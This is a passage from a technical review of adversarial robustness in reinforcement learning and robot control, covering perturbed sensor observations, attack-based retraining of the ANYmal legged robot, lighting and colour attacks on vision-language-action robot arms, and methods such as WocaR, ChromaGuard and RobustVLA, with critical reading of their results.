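The opponent's strength is hard to set. Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough opponent can stop any policy from doing the task. The opponent may also learn faster than the policy, which *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses by changing the training objective. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, unlike in image classification, disturbances compound over a run, so an aggressive attack can leave the policy with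 no useful reward to learn from, while a weak one teaches it little.

### Altered sensor readings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied an attacker who changes what the policy observes but not the robot's true state. The attacker can replace the observed state $s$ with any $\hat s$ in a perturbation set $B(s)$. In their walking tasks, this set allowed each normalised sensor reading to change by at most $\varepsilon$.

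They proved that some problems of this kind have no policy that is best from every starting state. In their three-state example, the ordinary optimal policy takes different actions in different states, so an attacker who swaps the readings reduces its reward to zero. A policy that acts at random ignores the readings and still earns some reward. Like the classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the example shows that robustness and ordinary performance can conflict, but it does not show that they conflict in walking.

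The obvious defence is to attack the policy's observations while it trains. Zhang and colleagues found that this usually failed, so they developed a penalty on changes in the policy's behaviour. It rests on a bound for the reward that the strongest attack can take away:

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

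$V$ is the expected total reward without an attack, and $\tilde V$ is the expected total reward under attack. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how far the attack shifts the probabilities of the policy's actions, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The constant $\alpha$ is $2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward per step.

The bound is very loose. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, although no run can have a discounted return above 100. The bound is therefore informative only if attacks shift the action probabilities by less than about 0.5%. It is useful mainly because it identifies that shift as the quantity to penalise.

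For PPO, a standard algorithm that draws each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

The penalty works much like the TRADES penalty for classifiers. An ordinary gradient attack can't start the inner maximisation from the unaltered reading, because the gradient there is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore either added random noise to the gradient steps or minimised an upper bound on the penalty, as certified training does.

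The table gives average rewards in three simulated tasks, including Humanoid, a body with 376 state values. "Attacked" means the lowest reward under any of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, undisturbed | Walker2d, attacked | Humanoid, undisturbed | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,168 | 733 | 4,620 | 914 | 5,271 | 884 |
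| Attacks on half the steps | 174 | 42 | −11 | −12 | 234 | 98 |
| Attacks on every step | 6 | 4 | −113 | −115 | 141 | 113 |
| Penalty, noisy gradients | 3,523 | 1,403 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Penalty, upper bound | 3,704 | 1,224 | 4,487 | 2,076 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

Policies trained with plain adversarial training earned rewards close to zero even without an attack. The penalty improved reward under attack in every case. It also raised reward without an attack in five of the six comparisons, by more than a fifth on Humanoid, but lowered it by 3% on Walker2d.

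Results were more mixed with DDPG, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action. The penalty raised undisturbed reward by about half on Ant, a four-legged body, and by at least 77% on Walker2d. It made a simulated arm slightly worse at reaching a target and lowered reward by 5% to 7% on Hopper, where it had raised reward with PPO. The reversal on Hopper suggests that the effect depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. The large gain on Walker2d is uncertain because the standard policy's reward averaged 1,870 with a standard deviation of 1,418 between runs.

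### Planning for future attacks

A policy that responds smoothly can still be vulnerable if it keeps the robot close to falling. Later methods therefore consider the reward over the whole run. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, alternating between training the attacker and training the policy as Pinto and colleagues did. This takes many additional simulated steps.

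Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoided training an attacker. Their method, WocaR, calculates which actions an attacker could provoke and estimates the reward that would follow from the worst of them:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that the policy might take there if someone altered its reading within the budget. The method bounds this set much as interval bound propagation does. It then trains the policy to maximize a mixture of ordinary and worst-case reward, and applies the smoothness penalty most strongly in states where a wrong action would do the most harm.

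Liang and colleagues compared six training methods under attacks that included two kinds of learned attacker. The reward reported under attack is again the lowest that each policy received in any of the attacks.

| Training | HalfCheetah, undisturbed | HalfCheetah, attacked | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, undisturbed | Walker2d, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7,117 | −660 | 3,167 | 160 | 4,472 | 804 |
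| Smoothness penalty | 3,632 | 2,512 | 3,705 | 856 | 4,487 | 1,042 |
| Learned attacker | 6,157 | 2,576 | 3,291 | 1,232 | 3,842 | 1,224 |
| Stronger learned attacker | 6,289 | 3,840 | 3,449 | 1,529 | 4,178 | 2,248 |
| RADIAL (certified bounds) | 4,724 | 2,674 | 3,740 | 1,439 | 5,251 | 1,395 |
| WocaR | 6,032 | 4,269 | 3,616 | 2,390 | 4,156 | 2,722 |

As with image classifiers, measured robustness fell when the attacks improved. On Walker2d, policies trained with the upper-bound version of the smoothness penalty earned a reward of 2,076 under attack in the 2020 study and 1,042 here.

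The tradeoff is clear on HalfCheetah, where every robust method lowered undisturbed reward, by 12% at best and by 49% for the smoothness penalty. By the break-even formula, WocaR gets a higher average reward than standard training if attackers disturb more than 18% of HalfCheetah runs or 14% of Walker2d runs. The smoothness penalty breaks even on HalfCheetah when attackers disturb 52% of runs. On Hopper, all five robust methods got higher rewards than standard training with or without an attack. The break-even estimates assume an attacker who alters every reading in the most harmful way, which is much worse than ordinary sensor noise.

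### Can the best policy also be the most robust one?

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that improving robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. They assumed that a small change in the observation never changes which action is best. An ideal policy would then choose the same action with or without an attack on its observations, so the best ordinary policy would also be the best robust one.

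On this view, real policies are fragile because training usually minimises the average error instead of the largest. Q-learning trains a network to predict the total reward that will follow each action. A network with a tiny average error can still make wrong predictions in small regions close to almost every state. An ordinary run seldom enters these regions, but an attacker can move the observation into one. Li and colleagues constructed a problem in which this happens, and proved that making the largest error small prevents it there. Their training method approximates minimising the largest error by giving extra weight to the worst errors in each batch.

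They tested the method on Atari games, using attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale. In RoadRunner, a standard policy scored 41,492 without an attack and 0 with one, while one version of the new method scored 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 with one. The robust policy had trained for 4.5 million steps beyond the standard policy's 6 million, which may account for some of the gain. In a separate comparison without attacks, a network trained on the usual average error scored 43,795 and one trained on the largest error scored 49,500, so the choice of error probably matters too.

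The assumption is less safe than Li and colleagues' estimate suggests. They estimate that the share of states violating it shrinks as $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the observation, which would make the share negligible for an image. But if predicted rewards vary continuously, a region where "left" is best must meet a region where "right" is best along a surface, and all states within $\varepsilon$ of that surface violate the assumption. Their share shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. A wrong choice near such a surface loses little reward, because both actions are almost equally good there, but an attacker can cause one at every step.

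In 2025 the group's *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* extended the method to PPO and simulated walking. The theory still assumes a finite list of actions, whereas a walking robot's motor commands vary continuously. The best command usually changes a little with every change in the robot's state, so the assumption that small changes in state leave the best action unchanged fails almost everywhere. It also fails for the linear controllers of Lee and colleagues, which do face a tradeoff.

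More recent work has focused on making such training practical. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adapts training against an attacker to algorithms that reuse stored experience. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the policy acts on attacked observations during fine-tuning, but the algorithm calculates its learning targets from the true states. This is possible in a simulator, where the true state is always available, but would be harder on a robot that learns in the field.

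### Why the tradeoff differs from image classification

Many different policies can earn nearly the same reward. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two routes home that earn the same reward if nothing goes wrong, but one passes so close to a bomb that a small error is fatal. A robot can often choose the safer policy and lose little reward, whereas a classifier has to label whatever image it receives. In Liang and colleagues' Walker2d experiments, the WocaR policy learned to walk with its body lowered. The exact results for linear controllers are similar, since a small change from the optimal gain barely worsens ordinary performance.

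A policy also gathers its own data, and a simulator can supply as many examples as the engineer has time to compute. This removes one cause of the accuracy loss in classifiers, a shortage of data. But the data depend on how well the policy performs. A robot that falls on its first step never experiences the second, so it can't learn how to take it, whereas an image classifier that makes a mistake still receives the next image with its correct label. This probably explains why training with attacks on every step left Hopper with a reward of 6. The smoothness penalty avoids the problem because the robot practises on unaltered readings and the attack is used only to compute the penalty.

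The same dependence can help when the disturbances are milder, because the robot learns to recover from pushes it survives. Standard training on these tasks is unreliable enough that such gains are possible. Where standard training already works well, as on HalfCheetah in the comparison by Liang and colleagues, robust training reduced ordinary reward.

### A four-legged robot on real ground

Simulated walkers have simple bodies, and most of these studies compare robust policies with standard ones that had no other protection. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, started from a much stronger policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. It had helped a team win a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for robots in underground tunnels. Its developers had already trained it with domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's physics,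 noise and pushes.

Shi and colleagues trained an attacker to find sequences of small disturbances that make the robot fall. The attacker could combine misleading speed commands, errors in the robot's estimate of its tilt, and light forces on its feet. They kept each disturbance within a range that the robot might encounter in use. For example, they limited the tilt error to 3 degrees, and the robot's own estimate was sometimes off by almost that much when it walked on a flat indoor floor.

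No single kind of disturbance toppled the robot within these limits, but any two together did. The attacker succeeded when rewarded for making the robot fall, but not when rewarded for lowering the walking policy's reward, because it then learned to make the robot walk badly without falling. A low reward in the simulated results may therefore not mean a dangerous failure.

Random tests would have missed weaknesses of this kind. On a simpler walking policy, none of four standard push tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker caused one every time. Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three did so within the five minutes allowed.

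The hardware test used false commands and tilt errors because the researchers could not reproduce the simulated forces exactly. On flat ground, the real robot stayed up when tilt errors were limited to 2 degrees and lost its balance when they could reach 3 degrees, as the simulation had predicted. The researchers stopped the failing trial just before the robot hit the floor.

They then continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. They kept the chance low because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious. Afterwards, a newly trained attacker couldn't topple the robot in simulation or on hardware, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered.

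Ordinary walking hardly changed:

| Terrain | Change in average speed error (millimetres per second) | Change in average joint torque (newton metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | +2 | +0.42 |
| Scattered stones | +6 | −0.26 |
| Regular stairs | +8 | +0.26 |
| Rough ground | −6 | −1.76 |

The speed error, which is the difference between commanded and actual speed, rose by less than a centimetre per second at worst. Shi and colleagues give only the changes, without the original values or their spread, so we can't express them as percentages or test whether they exceed chance. They also don't report a policy trained for the same additional time on random disturbances alone, which would have shown how much of the added robustness came from the attacker.

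The retrained robot also walked over slippery ditches, sand and mountain paths, so it showed no sign of the sharp decline that adversarially trained driving networks had suffered in unfamiliar conditions. But these were demonstrations, with no count of successes and failures.

A policy trained to resist one set of disturbances can remain vulnerable to others. In a simulated test with a simpler policy, Shi and colleagues trained an attacker that toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining made the policy resist these pushes, but a second attacker then toppled the robot by pushing it to the right, and the policy had to be retrained again.

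### Natural changes to the image

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found a gap of this kind in policies that play Atari games from the screen. The study compared standard policies with adversarially trained ones that used either the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues or RADIAL. Korkmaz altered the screen in ways that require no knowledge of the network, such as changing the brightness, blurring the picture or rotating it slightly. The study measured harm as the share of the score lost, from 0 for no effect to 1 when the score fell to the game's minimum.

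In the clearest result, brightening the image by adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the standard one. The smaller figure is only about 1% of the pixel range, but it exceeds the perturbation budget of 1 that Zhang and colleagues used for their Atari policies. If Korkmaz's policies were trained with the same budget, their training gave no protection against a shift of this size.

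Korkmaz's table of six alterations in two games gives weaker support. In its 24 comparisons with a standard policy, the adversarially trained policy lost a larger share of its score in 11, a smaller share in 8 and the same share in 5. None of the 11 differences exceeds 4 percentage points, because the alterations were strong enough to ruin the standard policies too. Rotating the BankHeist screen by 1.4 degrees, for example, reduced the standard policy's score by 99.7%. The largest difference in the table favours adversarial training. Blurring the BankHeist screen reduced the standard policy's score by 98%, but reduced the score of the policy with the smoothness penalty by only 0.3%.

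Korkmaz explains the pattern by the level of detail each change affects. Computed attacks mainly add fine detail, so training against them teaches a policy to ignore it. The policy may then depend more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fits both its resistance to blur and its collapse under changed brightness. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers had a similar weakness in heavy fog, which also alters broad contrast.

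*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the conclusion that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise, and *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) proposes detecting altered observations instead. Developers of robust training methods have not directly responded to that conclusion. Liang and colleagues cite Korkmaz's work without disputing it, as do Li and colleagues, and both groups' main comparisons use computed attacks within a fixed budget. The 2026 work on pessimistic Q-learning likewise excludes changes beyond the budget.

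The experiments with pushes come closest to contradicting Korkmaz's results, but they are compatible with them. Pinto and colleagues' policies coped better with changed mass and friction, and ANYmal coped better with a slippery surface. In both cases the training disturbances resembled the later change, since a slippery floor acts on the robot as an unexpected force at its feet. Tiny independent changes to pixels don't resemble a brighter room in the same way. Adversarial training could therefore make a walking policy that uses a camera better at balancing after a shove but worse at seeing when the light changes.

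## A robot arm under coloured light, 2026

Korkmaz's game-playing policies withstood computed attacks but collapsed when the screen became slightly brighter. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that training a robot arm to ignore changes in lighting also taught it to ignore the difference between a red ball and a blue one. This side effect was less visible than the one Korkmaz found, and a standard benchmark showed almost no sign of it.

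A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls the arm. It is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Most of the experiments use SmolVLA, a small open model. The simulated tests come from LIBERO, a widely used collection of tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task.

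### Spotlights in simulation

An automated search without access to the model's internals found fixed spotlight settings that made the simulated arm fail. Watanabe and colleagues then trained a second model on images with wide random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Hue is a colour's position in degrees around the colour wheel. The random shifts went up to 180° in either direction, so any hue could become any other.

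The table gives success rates in three groups of LIBERO tasks, with 500 trials per figure.

| Tasks | Training | Ordinary light | Random spotlight | Chosen spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Standard | 83.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Spatial | Wide colour changes | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object | Standard | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Object | Wide colour changes | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | Standard | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
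| LIBERO-10 | Wide colour changes | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

Spotlights with random settings caused most of the standard model's drop in performance, so its main weakness is unfamiliar lighting rather than settings chosen by an attacker. The success rate of OpenVLA, a much larger model with 7 billion weights, also fell to between 1.6% and 11.2% when the attacker chose the spotlights.

Judging by this table, the colour training is well worth doing. It causes no loss on the Object tasks, and by the break-even formula it is worthwhile on the Spatial tasks if attackers light more than about 4% of the runs. On LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks, the loss of 8.2 points is probably not due to chance, and the break-even point is 15% of runs. The spotlights chosen by the search harmed the retrained model hardly more than random ones did, so a better search might still find a light that defeats it.

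### The greyscale test

Watanabe and colleagues removed the colour from the retrained model's camera images to find out how it had become robust. The model did as well as before, with 90.5% success on grey images and 89.8% on coloured ones in the Object tasks. The standard model's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10% on the same tasks, and to zero on the other two groups of tasks. The researchers concluded that the retrained model had learned to discard colour.

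The test alone doesn't establish this. The random changes in training included saturation settings down to zero, which turns an image grey, so the retrained model had already been trained on nearly grey images. It could do these tasks without colour, but it might still have used colour when a task required it. The standard model's collapse is ambiguous too, because its training included no grey images.

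LIBERO can't settle the matter because its tasks rarely include two objects that differ only in colour. Its tasks also require little of a model in other ways. For example, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that still put the salad dressing in the basket when the instruction was a string of random letters.

### A red ball and a blue ball

Watanabe and colleagues therefore gave a real arm a task that depends on colour. They placed two balls of the same shape, one red and one blue, in front of a small six-jointed arm with two cameras and told it which one to pick up. They fine-tuned each model on 240 demonstrations, recorded by a person steering the arm remotely.

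In ordinary light, SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of trials after standard training and 48.8% after training with wide colour changes. Each figure comes from 80 trials, with 95% confidence intervals of 69–86% and 38–60%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained with colour changes picked up the wrong ball in 37 trials, or 90% of its failures. With 39 successes, its split between right and wrong balls was about what a coin toss would give.

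A second task, putting a single red ball into a black bin, did not need colour. The retrained model succeeded in 80% of 20 trials in ordinary light and 70% under the spotlight, compared with 70% and 0% for the standard model, so colour training was plainly worthwhile for this task. For the two-ball task, it raised success under the spotlight only from 27.5% to 40.0%, so it improves overall success only if attackers use the spotlight in more than about 71% of runs.

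### ChromaGuard

The remedy, ChromaGuard, varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness over the same ranges as before but leaves hue alone. The paper writes its objective as adversarial training with a perturbation set limited to changes that preserve hue, but training draws these changes at random instead of searching for the worst ones. ChromaGuard is therefore a form of data augmentation, which is why it takes about as long as ordinary augmentation. The study shows how the choice of perturbation set can affect results, but it doesn't measure the benefits or drawbacks of a true worst-case search.

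With ChromaGuard, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of 80 two-ball trials in ordinary light (interval 88–98%) and 88.8% under the spotlight (80–94%). It never picked the wrong ball in ordinary light. It did better than the standard model with and without the attack, so there is no tradeoff to calculate in this case. The varied images may have improved its results in ordinary light by reducing overfitting to a small set of demonstrations.

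The first version of the study had 40 trials per condition and covered both lights and both VLA models tested on the arm. The other model, π0.5, comes from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Model | Training | Success, ordinary light | Wrong ball, ordinary light | Success, spotlight | Wrong ball, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Standard | 77.5% | 1 of 40 | 27.5% | 7 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | Wide colour changes | 47.5% | 18 of 40 | 40.0% | 20 of 40 |
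| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 97.5% | 0 of 40 | 92.5% | 2 of 40 |
| π0.5 | Standard | 47.5% | 14 of 40 | 12.5% | 9 of 40 |
| π0.5 | Wide colour changes | 40.0% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 18 of 40 |
| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 55.0% | 18 of 40 | 70.0% | 10 of 40 |

The results for π0.5 are much weaker. In the larger set of trials, ChromaGuard raised its success rate in ordinary light only from 47.5% to 51.3%, and the confidence intervals (37–58% and 40–62%) overlap almost completely. Even with standard training, π0.5 often took the wrong ball, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to its pretraining. Because π0.5 could hardly tell the balls apart to begin with, these trials can't confirm that ChromaGuard preserves the ability to distinguish colours. ChromaGuard did make π0.5 far more robust to the spotlight.

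The confidence intervals don't cover chance differences between training runs, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

### Which changes matter

Watanabe and colleagues also trained other versions of SmolVLA. Some kept hue and one other property fixed, and one varied brightness and saturation over narrower ranges. The team tested each variant on the two-ball task with 40 trials per light, and ChromaGuard with 80.

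| Training | Ordinary light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Saturation also fixed | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Contrast also fixed | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Sharpness also fixed | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Brightness also fixed | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Narrower ranges | 82.5% | 45.0% |

No variant took the wrong ball in ordinary light, which supports the view that varying hue caused the colour errors. Wide ranges also seem to matter for robustness. Varying saturation made no measurable difference, and the effect of contrast could be chance. The large effect of sharpness is harder to explain, since a spotlight doesn't obviously blur or sharpen an image. That effect may partly reflect luck in a single training run.

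### What the training removes

A network trained on altered images with unaltered answers learns to ignore the alteration. When a random hue shift turns the red ball green, the instruction still contains the word "red" and the recorded movement still goes to that ball. If shifts are equally likely all the way round the colour wheel, both balls are equally likely to appear in any colour, so the model can't identify a ball from its colour alone. The model could still have compared the two balls, because a shift preserves their relative positions on the wheel, but SmolVLA evidently didn't learn to.

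Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the general problem. If a perturbation set includes changes that alter the right answer, a network trained to resist all of them must get some answers wrong. They examined a handwritten-digit classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 of the pixel range. They then made changes within this limit that caused human judges to see different digits. On the examples they made by hand, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time.

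This loss differs from the one in theories of fragile but useful features, where the attack itself destroys the information. The real spotlight left enough colour for ChromaGuard to find the right ball in most trials, but the wide colour changes removed that information, so the loss was avoidable.

Watanabe and colleagues kept SmolVLA's visual encoder, the part that processes the images, frozen, so it must still produce the same features as before. The later parts of the network have presumably learned to ignore the features that carry colour. The loss therefore does not necessarily affect the model's vision, although Watanabe and colleagues write that the training degrades the encoder.

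A narrower range of hues might also have avoided the problem. Red and blue are 120° apart, so shifts of less than 60° in either direction can never give them the same hue. By the same reasoning, a robust classifier exists when image classes are at least twice the attack budget apart. *RoboBERT* (2025) also varies colours to make a robot model rely on them less, but a range of 180° is extreme. It is ten times the default in LeRobot, the software that Watanabe and colleagues used. *SimWeaver* (2026) allows shifts of up to 54°, based on measured colour differences between its cameras. Watanabe and colleagues did not test a moderate range of hues.

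ChromaGuard varies brightness and saturation, so it should have trouble distinguishing colours that differ mainly in those properties, such as red and pink. To test this, the researchers replaced the blue ball with a pink object. ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials in ordinary light, compared with 65.0% for standard training and 50.0% for wide colour changes. Under the spotlight it succeeded in 72.5%, and in all 11 failures the arm picked the wrong object.

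So varying a property in training doesn't always make a model ignore it, possibly because a change in saturation affects both objects alike and the red one usually stays more saturated than the pink one. A task that depends on absolute brightness, such as checking whether an indicator lamp is lit, might suffer more. *Feature Dropout* (2022) gives a similar example from image recognition, where judging the time of day requires brightness and identifying a bird requires colour.

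Other experiments confirm that ignoring colour hurts performance more on some tasks than on others. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, tested a real arm with a policy that receives only the 3D shape of the scene. The arm picked up fruit in all ten trials but succeeded in only three of ten on each of two tasks that required colour. When colour was added to the policy's input, the arm succeeded in nine of ten trials on each of those two tasks.

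Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues had found the same pattern in image classifiers in *Planckian Jitter* (2022). Strong colour changes during pretraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, where colour matters little, from 41.9% to 59.9%. On a flower dataset, the same changes lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 30.0%, while varying only brightness and contrast raised it to 42.0%.

*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a video generator to redraw recorded demonstrations with one feature changed, such as an object's colour, and corrected the instructions to match. When a black bowl was redrawn in red, for example, "black bowl" became "red metal bowl". Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks stayed about the same, at 96.5% compared with 96.9%. On two real robots, success with recoloured objects rose from zero to 42.9% and 47.5%. The method did not improve performance under changed lighting, so it complements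 ChromaGuard but can't replace it.

### Stronger and changing light

ChromaGuard does not vary hue, yet a coloured light can change the hue of everything it falls on. A calculation suggests why omitting hue did so little harm. Zini and colleagues model a coloured light by multiplying the red, green and blue values of each pixel by those of the light. A blue ball with values (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) under a reddish light of (1, 0.4, 0.4) becomes (0.1, 0.04, 0.32). Its brightness falls by 60%, but its hue moves only from 240° to 253°. For strongly coloured objects, then, a moderately coloured light mostly changes brightness, which ChromaGuard does vary.

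An almost pure red light of (1, 0.1, 0.1), however, turns the same ball nearly black, with a hue of 313°, which is closer to red than to blue. ChromaGuard's training includes no such change.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, tested a real robot arm under bright red, green and blue lamps. A policy trained with random colour changes failed all 20 attempts under each lamp in both pick-and-place tasks. The policy was a much smaller network than SmolVLA, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that training with random colour changes doesn't always restore performance as fully as it did in LIBERO.

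Yang and colleagues handle brightness through the design of their image encoder rather than through random changes. The encoder processes eight versions of each image at different brightness levels and combines them so that a uniform change in brightness leaves the output unchanged, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its range. On the real arm, their policy's average success rate in dim light from the side was 73%, compared with 23% for the ordinary policy. Both policies succeeded 87% of the time in normal light. The design doesn't cover changes in the colour of the light.

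Watanabe and colleagues kept their spotlight fixed throughout each test. A lamp that flickers, moves or responds to the arm's movements could be harder to withstand, because the scene's appearance would change while the arm was already reaching for the ball.

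## Robot arms trained against many disturbances at once, 2025–2026

A single fixed spotlight tests only one of the disturbances a robot arm may face in a kitchen or factory, which also include a knocked camera, a worn motor or an instruction garbled by speech recognition. Two studies trained VLA models against many such disturbances at once and measured their success without disturbances before and after this training. In simulation, that undisturbed success fell by at most one percentage point at the chosen settings, far less than in most of the 2023 driving and gesture tests.

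### Worst-case noise in the actions

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) first tested existing models under 17 disturbances: five to the robot's actions, six to the camera images, three to the surroundings and three to the wording of the instruction. Action errors did the most damage; one error tends to lead to larger ones. The success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell to 52.4% on LIBERO when the noise in its actions reached 2.5% of their range, and to zero at 5%.

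Guo and colleagues therefore added worst-case action noise to the training of π0. This model produces a short sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and shifting them step by step towards a sensible movement, a technique called flow matching. In training, the computer blends a recorded action $A$ with random numbers $Z$ to get $A_\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)Z$, where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ receives this blend and the observation $o$, meaning the camera images and the instruction, and learns to output the difference $Z-A$. Its ordinary loss is

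$$\|v_\theta(A_\tau,o)-(Z-A)\|^2 .$$

Adding noise $\delta$ to the recorded action changes both the blend and the target. The added loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|v_\theta(A_\tau+\tau\delta,\,o)-(Z-A)+\delta\|^2 .$$

A three-step PGD attack searches for the worst $\delta$ within a budget of 0.03, or 1.5% of the action range. The full objective weights the ordinary loss and the added loss equally.

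The added loss appears to increase the penalty on small errors the most in relative terms, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a penalty on outliers. Let $e_j$ be the network's error on one number in the action, and suppose the noise hardly changes the network's output. The worst noise then moves the target directly away from the output, so the squared error becomes $(|e_j|+\varepsilon)^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, an error of 0.1 counts 69% more than before, but an error of 1.0 counts only 6% more. The added pressure on small errors may help with precise grasps.

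In this training, the observation $o$ stays the same when the action changes, so the training data never includes the scene that a wrong movement would produce. The network can learn to be more precise, but it isn't trained to recover from a wrong movement.

### Altered inputs and how the method chooses them

Guo and colleagues assume that input disturbances, such as a tilted camera image or a reworded instruction, leave the right action unchanged. They train the network to output the recorded action from the altered input as well as the original. They also add a small worst-case change to the pixels, with a budget of 8 and three attack steps. They call the result a TRADES objective, but both added terms use the recorded action as the target, where TRADES would use the network's own output on the unattacked input.

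Training on every disturbance equally would waste time on those that the network already handles. The method therefore treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The payout $r_i$ of disturbance $i$ is the increase in loss that it causes, rescaled to a common range. At step $n$ the method picks the disturbance with the highest value of

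$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ counts how often it has picked disturbance $i$ and $\alpha$ is 1. The square root is a bonus for disturbances that it has seldom tried. After 100 steps, a disturbance picked 50 times has a bonus of 0.30 and one picked five times has a bonus of 0.96. The method then picks the rarer one unless the payout of the other is at least 0.66 higher.

The printed pseudocode contradicts this description. It uses the negative of the loss as the reward, which would favour the least harmful disturbance. The results suggest that the actual code follows the text.

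### Results in simulation

The table averages the published success rates on LIBERO over each kind of disturbance. BYOVLA is an earlier defence that repaints distracting parts of the camera image while the robot works.

| Training or defence | Undisturbed | Actions | Images | Surroundings | Instructions | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, ordinary | 96.0% | 44.5% | 62.6% | 74.8% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
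| Random input disturbances | 94.8% | 44.3% | 69.9% | 67.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| BYOVLA | 95.2% | 43.6% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| RobustVLA, action noise only | 96.0% | 52.8% | 62.0% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 64.8% |
| RobustVLA, altered inputs only | 94.9% | 48.5% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 77.4% | 71.7% |
| RobustVLA without the bandit | 94.9% | 53.3% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% | 69.3% |
| RobustVLA | 95.5% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 76.9% | 88.5% | 76.6% |

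RobustVLA loses 0.5 points of undisturbed success and gains 14.0 points under disturbance. It completes more tasks overall, by the break-even formula, if disturbances affect more than about 3.4% of runs and all 17 disturbances are equally common. The loss may be noise, since the difference would have a standard error of about 0.6 points if each figure comes from 2,000 trials, or 500 for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. Changing the bandit's settings one at a time also moved undisturbed success between 93.8% and 96.2%.

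Training with random disturbances did worse than ordinary training, whether or not the test included a disturbance, so varied inputs aren't enough by themselves. The bandit seems to account for much of the difference. Removing it lowered the success rate from 92.7% to 62.3% with shifted images and from 94.4% to 70.7% with rotated images.

Most of the improvement is against camera disturbances. The success rate with dead pixels, for instance, rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. It rose only from 37.1% to 40.8% when a force pushed the arm, a disturbance that was absent from training. Such a small gain would be expected, since the method does not train the network to recover.

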